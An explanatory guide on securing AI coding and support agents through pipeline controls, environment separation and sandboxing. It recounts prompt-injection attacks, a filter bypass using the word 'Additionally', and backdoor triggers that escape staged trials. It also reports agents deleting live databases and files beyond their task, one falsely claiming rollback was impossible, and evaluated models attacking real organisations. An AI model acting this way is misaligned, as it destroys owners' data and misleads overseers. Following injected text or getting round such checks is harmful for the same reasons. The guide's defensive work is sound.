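Google's workflow checked which account had posted the command, but an outsider could control what that account posted. Pillar recommends separate bot accounts and a start signal that untrusted text can't produce. For the shop, that signal could be a button that a developer presses on a page no agent can reach. The code-fixing agent also had a list of permitted commands, but it could bypass the list because Git was on it. Git can run other programs, and the agent could write a program for Git to run.

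### Credentials, network access and shared files

The job that releases the application needs publishing rights, but its credentials can be short-lived. Under the OpenID Connect standard, the pipeline platform signs a statement identifying the repository and workflow that are running. The package registry or cloud service checks the signature and issues a credential that expires soon afterwards. The shop should configure these services to accept statements only from its release workflow on the main branch, so that the labelling agent's job can't obtain a publishing credential.

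Cline now publishes to npm only this way. Before the change, the exposed token still worked eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. A short-lived credential from the same period would have expired long before then.

Short credential lifetimes help much less against an attacker who acts immediately. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked credential and signed in to a company's cloud account. It began copying data from the company's store of secrets five minutes after starting the search. Malicious code inside the release job can also request a valid credential for itself. In the attack route Rizwan describes, the planted files would have run in that job, so Cline's decision to stop using caches in its release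 workflows was probably at least as important as the new credentials.

Files left over from earlier runs can cause similar problems. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security manipulated an agent in a workflow for OpenAI's Codex through a file left by an earlier agent run. Reading jobs should therefore start each run on a clean machine and share no cache with anything that holds a credential. They should also take their instruction files from the main branch, whatever the proposed change contains.

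A reading job needs few network connections, often only one to the model supplier. A short list of permitted domains keeps a hijacked agent from sending data to an arbitrary server. The list works less well if a permitted domain hosts content uploaded by outsiders. In another test, Novee's researchers got data out of a Claude Code workflow by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository they controlled. The suppliers have since issued fixes.

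Shared pipeline steps need fixed commit hashes, as outside packages do. Cline's workflow specified a dated model version but loaded the agent software through a movable tag.

A team can also require a person's approval before an agent starts on a stranger's contribution. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this blocks an attack only if the person refuses. Once the agent runs, it is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

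### GitHub's published design

In 2026, GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the technical details. The design follows most of the arrangement above, whereas Cline's agent followed almost none of it.

| Control | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Cline's issue agent |
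|---|---|---|
| No writing by the agent | Read-only; separate jobs carry out its requests after it finishes | Could write to issues and, through its shell, to the shared cache |
| No secrets in the agent's job | Separate containers hold the model key and other tokens | Model key within the agent's reach |
| Checks on output | Code limits the type, number and content of writes, then a second AI agent looks for threats | None; the agent acted directly |
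| Outbound traffic | List of permitted domains | Unrestricted by default |
| Shared steps | The system replaces version names with exact hashes | Movable tag |

Keeping the model key in a separate container stops a hijacked agent from stealing it. The agent can still use the key, because the container forwards whatever requests the agent sends, so the key also needs a spending limit.

GitHub differs from the shop's arrangement mainly in letting an agent write free text. Ordinary code can cap the number of comments or pull requests, strip out web addresses and remove text that looks like a credential, but it can't determine whether a paragraph is confidential, so GitHub leaves that kind of judgement to the second AI agent. That agent can only block a write, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so the two are far from independent.

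These controls have modest drawbacks. GitHub says that handling writes separately adds one job to each run. Some coding agents also fail inside a container. For these, GitHub offers a looser mode that gives the agent write access to the machine's home directory. Before using it, a team should check that no earlier step has left a credential there.

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) showed how a team's own settings can undo much of this protection. The attacked workflow could read an organisation's private repositories and post comments on its public ones. An outsider opened an issue written as a plausible request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a private file into a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had blocked some versions of the request, but adding the word "Additionally" got past them.

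Noma, the company behind the demonstration, says that nobody can fix the flaw in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. That is probably true of the model's tendency to follow such requests, but a team can still prevent this leak. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can read other repositories only if the team supplies an extra access token, which the team can leave out. If the agent needs private files, the team can restrict its public output to fixed labels. Isbarov and colleagues use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, strangers' text and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these stops a leak like Levi's, although a hijacked agent that can write could still do other damage.

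### Releasing a new version in stages

Even a perfectly secure pipeline can release a version of the support assistant that behaves badly. There is little research on the release stage. Chitraju and Pritom's mapping study of November 2026 found that deployment was the least studied stage of language-model use in DevSecOps, with 2 of 21 studies, though planning and review had only three each. Both deployment studies examined using models to diagnose or improve pipelines, not how to release a new model safely. The method below therefore comes from ordinary software practice and basic probability.

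Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a newer hosted model. The shop requests the current model by its dated name, so it can choose when to switch. It records the model name, prompt, settings and tool list together as one numbered release so that it can restore the whole combination later. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the shop should start its trial of the new model well before the current one is retired, while it can still switch back.

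The new release first has to pass the fixed set of 200 test messages, which catches frequent mistakes. But a version that takes a bad action on one request in 100 would still pass all 200 about 13% of the time.

The test set should include prompt injections, since resistance to them varies a lot between models. Hamsen and colleagues cite a 40.7% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts for Sonnet 4.5 and 21.7% for Opus 4.6. For the small Haiku 4.5, the figure was 58.4% in only 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts on Opus 4.6 would be about 2.4%, so switching from Opus to Haiku to save money would make a 10-attempt attack roughly 24 times as likely to work. These models are no longer new, but switching to a smaller model to save money is still tempting.

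After the tests, the shop sends a small share of real traffic to the new version. It assigns customers at random, keeps each customer on one version, and compares the two over the same days. If a version takes a bad action with probability p on each request, and requests are independent, the chance of at least one bad action in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. For small p, a 95% chance needs about 3 ÷ p requests. If the assistant handles 2,000 requests a day and a tenth of them go to the new version, the trial takes 15 days.

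Sending only a tenth of the traffic to the new version limits the number of bad actions it takes before anyone notices the first. If a false refund goes unnoticed for three days, the new version would take about six more bad actions in that time with all the traffic, but only 0.6 with a tenth of it. The expected number of bad actions in the first 3,000 requests is three either way, although sending everyone to the new version would get through those requests in a day and a half.

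The formula gives the chance that a bad action happens, but the shop also has to notice it. If staff would recognise only half of the bad actions, the trial needs about 6,000 requests for the same 95% chance of catching one. Simple counts help, such as how often each version issues refunds or makes a call that the payment service rejects. Suppose 4% of the 27,000 requests to the old version over those 15 days lead to a refund, compared with 5% of the 3,000 to the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1–2% of the time, so someone should look at the extra refunds.

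If nothing goes wrong in the trial, the shop can widen it to half the customers and then to all of them. But p could still be above zero. A version that misbehaves on one request in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of doing so at least once during the trial, but would do so about 73 times in a year of full traffic. The refund caps therefore have to stay in place after the trial.

### Why a rare trigger escapes the trial

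The arithmetic assumes that trial requests resemble later ones. A model with a backdoor breaks that assumption. Suppose a certain phrase makes the assistant approve any refund, and the phrase appears by accident in one request in 10 million. The chance that a trial of 3,000 requests includes the phrase is 0.03%. For a 95% chance, the shop would need 30 million requests, which is 41 years of its full traffic.

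Even that overstates the trial's usefulness, because the attacker decides when the phrase appears. They can wait until the new version serves every customer and then send the phrase a hundred times in an hour. The probability of a bad action is close to zero throughout the trial and close to one during the attack, so no single value of p describes both. The same applies to behaviour that starts on a certain date, and to a model that acts differently when it detects a test.

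A staged release is also a poor test for a coding agent, because insecure code may cause no visible problems during the trial. Security tests and review of each change have to catch it instead.

### Withdrawing a bad version

Before the trial, the shop should decide what would end it, for example a single refund to the wrong customer. Otherwise, people who have spent weeks on the new version may find reasons to continue. Changing one setting should be enough to restore the earlier model, prompt and tools together. Since the shop has already approved that combination, whoever is on duty can make the change without a new review. They should then send a test request and check that the logged model identifier is the old one.

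Cline's failed token replacement shows why that last check is worthwhile. Its staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests the old credential to confirm it no longer works. The shop should do the same with any credential the bad version could have used.

Software is harder to withdraw once customers have installed it. On 17 February, Cline published a clean version with a higher number so that new installations would fetch it. A few minutes later, it marked the bad version as deprecated, which on npm adds a warning but leaves the package available. Neither step removed OpenClaw from machines that already had it, so Cline had to ask users to uninstall it.

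Cline also had to find out whether the intruder had released anything else. It checked every version published since 21 December, when the vulnerable agent first ran. It matched the editor extensions to recorded pipeline runs, compared the npm packages file by file with the source code, and found no other unauthorised releases. Cline could make these checks because it could link each version to an exact state of its code. The shop needs an equivalent record for its assistant, with the release number attached to every refund, so that it can find the refunds that a bad version issued.

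## Separating development from production

The checks in a pipeline protect the live system only if nobody can change that system another way. The production password in the shop's inventory, for example, would let a developer or a coding agent bypass every check. Separating development from production removes these other ways in, so a mistake or attack in development can't affect what customers use.

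### What has to be separate

The shop needs to separate five things:

| Separate | At the shop | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One hosting account for development and another for production | A credential for the whole account works in every environment |
| Credentials | Production services reject every development key | An agent finds a live password during a development task and uses it |
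| Data stores | Two databases on two servers | A test command changes real orders |
| Network routes | The live database accepts connections only from the live application and the release job | A leaked password works from any laptop |
| Power to delete | Only two named owners can delete a live database, using logins they keep for that purpose | One mistaken command removes everything |

Teams often have less separation than they think. Hosting services let a customer create environments called "staging" and "production" within one account, but a credential that covers the whole account works in both. Separate accounts can fail in the same way if one person's login opens both and that person creates a token with all their permissions. The few people who manage the shop's production account therefore have a second login for it, which they never use on a machine where a coding agent runs.

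People and agents can also mistake one environment for another if they rely on the names of settings. On Replit, a platform where people build and host applications with an AI agent, the setting `DATABASE_URL` exists in both development and production but holds a different address in each. Replit also warns that `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` can appear in a development session, because it describes Replit's own platform and not the customer's application.

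Network rules can stop a laptop from connecting to the live database, but the hosting company's management interface is usually reachable from anywhere on the internet. Someone with the right token can use that interface to delete the database without connecting to it.

### Changing the live system only through the pipeline

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to build a feature that lets customers add a gift message to an order. The agent writes a *migration*, a file of commands that changes the database's structure, and tries it on the development database. The migration then goes through a pull request like any other change. The pipeline applies it to staging first, and then the release job uses a short-lived credential to apply it to the live database. Neither the developer nor the agent holds a credential that can alter live data.

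Harmful changes can still reach production when an application is published. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, its agent can't modify the production database, but publishing carries over any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables. Someone has to notice such deletions before publishing to keep them out of production.

Ordinary code can help with that. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how version 8 of Prisma, a migration tool made by Madden's company, labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. The shop's pipeline could treat a destructive operation like a deletion in a Terraform plan and show the database's owner how many rows would disappear. It is safer still to add the new column in one release and delete the old one several weeks later,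 once nothing uses it.

Restricting the pipeline doesn't help if a live credential is available elsewhere. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* recounts a case in which the production pipeline could run only two safe migration commands, but a coding agent wiped the database from another working copy of the code. That copy contained a settings file with the live database's address, which the agent's command used automatically. Without the file, the same command would have acted on a local database and done no damage.

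### Read-only views and masked copies

Developers sometimes need production data, for instance to find out why an order failed. The shop can provide a *view*, a saved query that returns only chosen columns, such as the order number, status and error code. The developer's login can read the view and nothing else. The database has to enforce this restriction, because a read-only mode in the agent's software would still leave the agent with a password that allows writes. The shop runs the view on a *replica*, a second copy of the database that updates continuously, so a slow query doesn't delay customers.

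The view should leave out customers' names, addresses and any text they wrote. A coding agent that reads a gift message from the live database is exposed to prompt injection, just as the support assistant is, and the coding agent can also run shell commands.

A *masked copy* is more useful for building and testing. It keeps the structure of the live data but replaces personal details with invented ones. Each customer needs the same invented details throughout the copy, or the orders will no longer match the accounts.

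Replacing each value with its hash gives consistent results, but an attacker may be able to recover the original by hashing every possible value. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in 10 seconds. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays in production. If nobody will need to trace a masked record back to the customer, random replacements are safer, and the shop can destroy the list that matches them to the originals.

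Masking column by column misses names inside free text, so the shop replaces customers' messages with invented ones. It must do the same with the support assistant's conversation logs and the index of documents the assistant searches, which may also contain the original text. Unusual orders can still identify people. Someone who knows that a neighbour bought a harp on 3 March could find their record. Shifting all of a customer's dates by the same random number of days makes this harder, but the copy should still be kept confidential.

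The masking program should run in production and send the masked copy to development, because development would need a production credential to fetch the data itself. To check the masking, the team can add a fictional customer with a distinctive name to the live database and then search the masked copy for that name.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of the database's host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

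The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. That required a Railway token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to manage what is hosted there. The volume was the live one. Railway's system deleted it immediately, without requiring confirmation, and by Crane's account this took nine seconds.

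The request contained the token and the volume's identifier, but not the name of an environment. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That isn't good evidence of the cause. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which draws on an interview with Crane, points out that an agent can produce a convincing explanation with no causal connection to what it did. The token and the command are much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on both. Crane's project rules also prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but they didn't prevent the deletion.

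On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything newer.

Early reports therefore described a lasting loss, but Railway recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) corrected the outlet's earlier report and quoted Crane's announcement. The 30-hour figure for the outage is also doubtful, because PocketOS's customers were already working again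 with the old data when Crane wrote his post.

Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. That figure leaves out most of the wait, because Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday, and he announced the recovery on Sunday.

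Crane believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. PocketOS evidently didn't know it could rely on those copies, and only Railway could restore them, so teams have good reason to keep their own backups outside the hosting account.

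### Railway's token scopes and delayed deletion

Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, and lists four kinds of access:

- An account token covers everything in the account, across every workspace its owner belongs to.
- A workspace token covers one workspace, and suits a team's pipeline.
- A project token covers one project, and the team can narrow it to a single environment.
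- OAuth gives an outside application only the permissions that a user has granted it.

He accepts that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

The request to delete the live volume would have failed if the agent's machine had held only a project token for staging. A narrower token might still have allowed the deletion if it was for production. Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service. In Abdelwahab's list, account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and only OAuth limits particular actions. A production token therefore doesn't belong on a machine where an agent does development work.

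Before the incident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them. Railway has since applied the same delay to its API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. With this delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as someone noticed it.

The delay is less useful for data that people rarely open. If someone at the shop checks an archive once a week and an agent deletes it at a random time, the chance that the next check falls within 48 hours of the deletion is about 29%. The shop should alert its owners whenever a deletion is scheduled. The delay also applies only to deletions through Railway. Anyone with the database's own password can still delete every table inside the volume.

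Railway's restricted environments are closer to the separation the shop needs. Team members who aren't administrators can release code to them by pushing it to the repository, but can't see the environments' settings or logs. Railway was also promoting its Guardrails feature, but the feature's two policies at the time covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletion.

### The SaaStr and Claude Opus 5 deletions

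In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. SaaStr says it had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

The application used a single database for both development and live use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. So when database queries returned empty results during development, the commands the agent ran in response acted on live records. A separate development database would have prevented the loss. The agent's output also wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

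Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases within days. At first, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, developers had to move changes into production by hand, and the separation did not yet cover stored passwords and files. Replit's agent now cannot modify production databases directly. For applications that still use the earlier type of development database, Replit gives instructions for creating a separate production database by hand.

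A separate development database doesn't protect the live one if the agent has the live one's address and password. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes such a case from 28 July 2026, reported on Reddit by a pseudonymous developer. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which works out what a migration has to change. The command can use a *shadow database*, a disposable database in which Prisma replays the earlier migrations. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without a confirmation prompt. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma erased the contents of all 22 tables.

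Citing the developer's post, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (in Russian) that the losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Prisma rebuilt the tables from outdated migration files, so two newer tables disappeared completely. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

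Separate credentials would also have stopped this, because an agent with only a development login couldn't have given Prisma access to the live database. A list of forbidden commands might not have stopped it, because someone who blocks "drop" and "reset" could easily allow "diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison.

Madden describes what appears to be the same incident, though he doesn't name the model, and blames the tools more than the agents. Older tools' error messages even include the option that overrides a safety warning, so an agent trying to make a command succeed can add it. Prisma 8 needs no shadow database, and it refuses to run a migration unless the database is at the expected version. Madden is promoting a product, but his argument is reasonable, and he acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the live credentials from connecting directly to the database.

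### What separation costs

The most visible cost is duplicate infrastructure. If the shop's live servers cost $2,000 a month, a development environment a quarter of the size costs $500. Staging should match production more closely but needs to run only during rehearsals, so a full-size copy running 60 hours a month adds about $164. Together they cost about $664 a month, or $8,000 a year. If a day without orders costs the shop $20,000, the separation pays for itself by preventing one lost day every two and a half years. Full-size staging isn't worth the money for a hobby project like the one in the Opus 5 case, but a small local database costs almost nothing.

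Some faults also get through testing because test data differs from live data. Suppose one order in 5,000 combines a gift card with a partial refund, and the agent's invoice code fails on such orders. A random sample of 2,000 orders has a 67% chance of containing none. A masked copy of all 200,000 orders would contain about 40. The shop can also keep a small set of awkward cases and add to it whenever an unexpected one causes a fault.

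The software can differ as well. Since December 2025, Replit has run development databases on its own infrastructure and production databases at another company, Neon. The two have different storage limits and connection behaviour, so a change that works in development may fail in production. Replit therefore offers a temporary, isolated copy of production where developers can try a change before publishing it. At the shop, such a copy would need masked data or the same access rules as production.

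Separation is also inconvenient enough that people undo it. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separate databases annoying during active development, and a reply suggests pointing the live application at the development database. That would recreate the arrangement SaaStr had. Developers are less likely to bypass the separation if one command gives them a fresh, masked copy of the production data within a few minutes.

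### Emergency access that expires

Some faults can't wait for the pipeline, and the pipeline itself may be broken. If the shop has no official way to reach production in an emergency, somebody will probably keep a private copy of the password. SaaStr's recommendation after its own incident was that agents should have direct production access only with explicit, temporary authorisation and full records. The same rule suits people:

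1. The person on duty files a request that gives the fault, the access needed and the time required.
2. A second person approves the request on their own device with a hardware key, which has to be touched by hand.
3. An access service creates a new login that works for one hour and only for the database and actions in the request. The service can't grant the power to delete a database or its backups.
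4. The person on duty connects from a machine that has no coding agent on it.
5. The database sends a record of every command to storage in a separate account, where the person using the login can't alter it.
6. When the hour ends, the service disables the login and closes any open connections.
7. The next day, someone else compares the commands with the request. Any lasting repair also goes through the pipeline, so that the next release doesn't overwrite it.

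Teams can easily forget to close existing database connections when a login expires. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so a session can continue for hours after the login has expired.

A permanent password works for all 8,760 hours of the year. With two one-hour emergencies a month, temporary logins work for 24 hours a year, so a thief who finds one at a random time has about a 0.3% chance that it still works. As in the pipeline, expiry does little against an agent that acts immediately. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, and a temporary login lasts an hour, so the login can't delete databases and the machine has no agent on it. If the person on duty wants an agent's help, the agent can suggest commands from a separate machine, using the read-only view, and the person can decide which ones to type.

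The shop loses orders while it waits for approval. At $20,000 a day, a ten-minute wait costs about $140, which is a small price for a second opinion before someone changes live data by hand. In case the access service fails in the same outage, the shop can keep one spare credential in a safe, set an alarm to go off when it is used, and replace it afterwards. It should rehearse the whole procedure twice a year.

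### Testing the separation

The best way to test the separation is to open an ordinary development session, try every credential available there against production, and record which ones work. The tester uses the same machine and user account as the coding agent, since another account might have access to different files. Production's owners need to know about the test in advance so that they don't mistake it for an attack.

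The search covers settings files, environment variables, old scripts, command history, earlier versions of the code and the saved logins of command-line tools, and it has to include folders outside the current project. The tester then tries each credential against every production service that accepts that type, whatever its label. Testing PocketOS's domain token only on domains would have missed its wider access.

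For each credential, a script attempts to connect, read, write and delete, in that order. It attempts deletions only on an empty volume and an empty table that the owners create in production for this test. The script should also try one credential that the owners know will work. If that attempt fails, the script is faulty, and its other failed attempts do not show that production is blocking those credentials.

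At the shop, the record might look like this:

| Credential | Where it was | Result against production | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development database login | Project settings | Refused | None |
| Login for the read-only view | Project settings | Read the permitted columns; couldn't write | None |
| Payment key | Environment variable | Worked only in the payment service's test mode | None |
| Hosting token labelled "domains" | Old script in another folder | Deleted the empty volume | Cancel it and create a narrower one outside the agent's reach |

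This test might not reveal that both environments share one database, because the development login could appear to work normally. To check, the tester adds a fictional order through the development application and searches for it in the live one. If the order appears there, the shop has the same problem SaaStr had. The team should repeat both checks whenever it adds a tool, a credential or a new developer's machine, and rerun the script after each repair.

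## Confining the code that AI components run

Separate environments protect the live system, but a coding agent can still damage the machine it works on. The commands it runs on a laptop normally have all the permissions of the developer who started it, so they could delete the developer's files or send the shop's source code to a stranger. A sandbox limits what those commands can access.

### Three kinds of sandbox

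The lightest kind of confinement uses the operating system's permission rules. The agent software starts each command with extra restrictions, which also apply to any program the command starts. For example, a test script might be allowed to write to the project folder but nowhere else on the disk. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, lists the mechanisms OpenAI's coding agent uses: Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and restricted access tokens on Windows. Windows was the hardest of the three, and OpenAI built its own sandbox for it after rejecting the existing options.

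These rules add little delay, but some programs don't work under them. According to Anthropic, Docker fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted server. Sandboxed commands also share the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. The kernel controls access to files, memory and devices, so a flaw in it can let a command escape the sandbox.

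A *container* gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network. The developer's personal files aren't visible inside unless someone adds them. A container takes longer to start than a restricted command, and the team has to install the project's tools in it. Most containers share the host's kernel, and a guide from the University of Cambridge notes that programs have escaped through kernel flaws. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the containers that run code for its claude.ai chat service use gVisor, a layer that handles many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel.

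A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a second flaw in the *hypervisor*, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. A whole operating system has to start, which is a drawback. In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent software out of the virtual machine and left only the code execution inside. Cowork's isolation also prevents a company's security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve logs afterwards.

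The defaults differ between products. Codex restricts commands through the operating system and turns network access off, according to OpenAI. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it, and it doesn't run on native Windows. If a part the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, so the shop should set it to refuse to start. Docker (2026) offers microVMs for several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but developers have to opt in.

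All three kinds of confinement work about equally well against ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. The stronger kinds matter more when an agent might exploit a flaw to escape. The shop can use operating-system rules while a developer works alongside the agent, and a microVM for unattended runs or tasks that include text from strangers.

### A writable work folder

The most basic setting lets the agent write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. A case from September 2026, reported in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, illustrates its value. A developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, although the account comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

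The developer had told the agent to repair copies of some software and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that one test copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live original files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the originals. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the local Git repository, so the developer couldn't restore them from the version history.

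If the sandbox had made only the test copy writable, the operating system would have blocked deletion of the live files, whether or not the agent recognised a junction. Watching the agent would have been less effective, because at the alleged rate of about 468 files a second, stopping it after ten seconds would still have meant losing nearly 4,700 files. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar accident, in which an agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

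The restriction wouldn't have helped if the developer had started the agent in a folder that held both the copy and the originals. Inside the work folder, Claude Code's sandbox protects some of Git's settings and scripts, but not the stored file contents. Because the developer was using Windows, they would have had to run Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows, to turn on the sandbox.

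If a team writes its own path checks, the software must find the real location that a link points to before checking whether the agent may use it. If it checks first, a link inside the permitted folder can pass the check but lead outside the folder.

Some files inside the folder also need protection, because programs outside the sandbox later run them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, to the scripts that Git runs automatically, and to the files that a command line loads on startup. Otherwise, a confined command could write instructions there that later run with the developer's full permissions. The agent's unreviewed test scripts would also have those permissions if a developer ran them in an ordinary terminal, so the shop should run them in the sandbox too.

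Even when their writes are restricted, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. The shop should block read access to the home folder and allow only the project.

Several parts of Claude Code run outside this sandbox, including its built-in file tools and local MCP servers. Anthropic says that putting everything behind one boundary requires running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. A command that fails in the sandbox can run again outside it with approval. If the developer has already approved all `curl` commands, for example, the retry runs without a prompt. The shop should turn these retries off.

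### Outbound traffic

Limits on file and network access depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent can send out any file it can read. Without file limits, it can alter a program that has network access and use it to send data.

Anthropic tested the first risk in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for hostile text had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside server would have stopped the theft.

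The safest rule denies all outbound traffic except to listed destinations. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands reach the network only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that compares each requested address with the list. By default, the proxy checks the server's name but does not decrypt the traffic. A hostile command may therefore be able to reach an unlisted server by naming a permitted one that shares the same hosting service.

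Even without such tricks, attackers can steal data through a permitted server. A security researcher showed this with Claude Cowork, which had to reach Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the work folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's file storage service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic fixed the leak by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats each entry on the list of approved addresses as permission to use everything the server offers.

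The shop's package mirror is therefore part of the boundary. If it downloads missing packages on request, an agent that exploits a flaw in the mirror gains the mirror's internet access. If the mirror accepts uploads, the agent could publish a package that developers install on unprotected machines. The shop should let the agent download only packages that the mirror already holds. It should also install security updates for the mirror as promptly as for the sandbox.

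OpenAI's Codex configuration for its own staff is a workable compromise. It allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. For unattended runs, the shop should block unfamiliar domains, since nobody is there to approve them.

### Credentials, time and resources

A sandboxed agent sometimes needs a credential, for example to download private code. A proxy can hold the real one outside the sandbox:

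1. The agent's command receives a placeholder that has no value elsewhere.
2. The command includes the placeholder in its request to the code host.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. The code host accepts the request, and the token never enters the sandbox.

Claude Code supports this, but the proxy can replace the placeholder only if it is configured to decrypt traffic. Each credential should also have a list of the servers that may receive it. Without that list, the proxy sends the real token to any permitted server to which the command sends the placeholder. As with the model key in GitHub's design, a hijacked agent can still use the token during the session, so the token needs narrow permissions.

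A time limit ends runs that go wrong slowly. If the shop's coding tasks rarely take more than 20 minutes, the shop can stop unattended runs after two hours. That limit won't stop a deletion that takes 103 seconds. Containers and virtual machines can also cap memory, processor time and disk space, so a faulty test doesn't slow down everything else on the machine.

### The open connection in Anthropic's security tests

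Even a well-designed sandbox fails if someone leaves its network connection open. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own security evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations in all.

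The models hadn't needed to defeat a sandbox to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Each model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text, and the prompt stated that there was no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every network route beforehand, and nobody was monitoring the runs live.

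The tasks made the problem worse because the prompts set no limits on where a model could search, and one fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. When models couldn't reach their intended targets, they looked for others.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but withdrew that interpretation after further tests. It found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that they pursued their task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic nevertheless believes that the isolation it had intended would have prevented the incidents.

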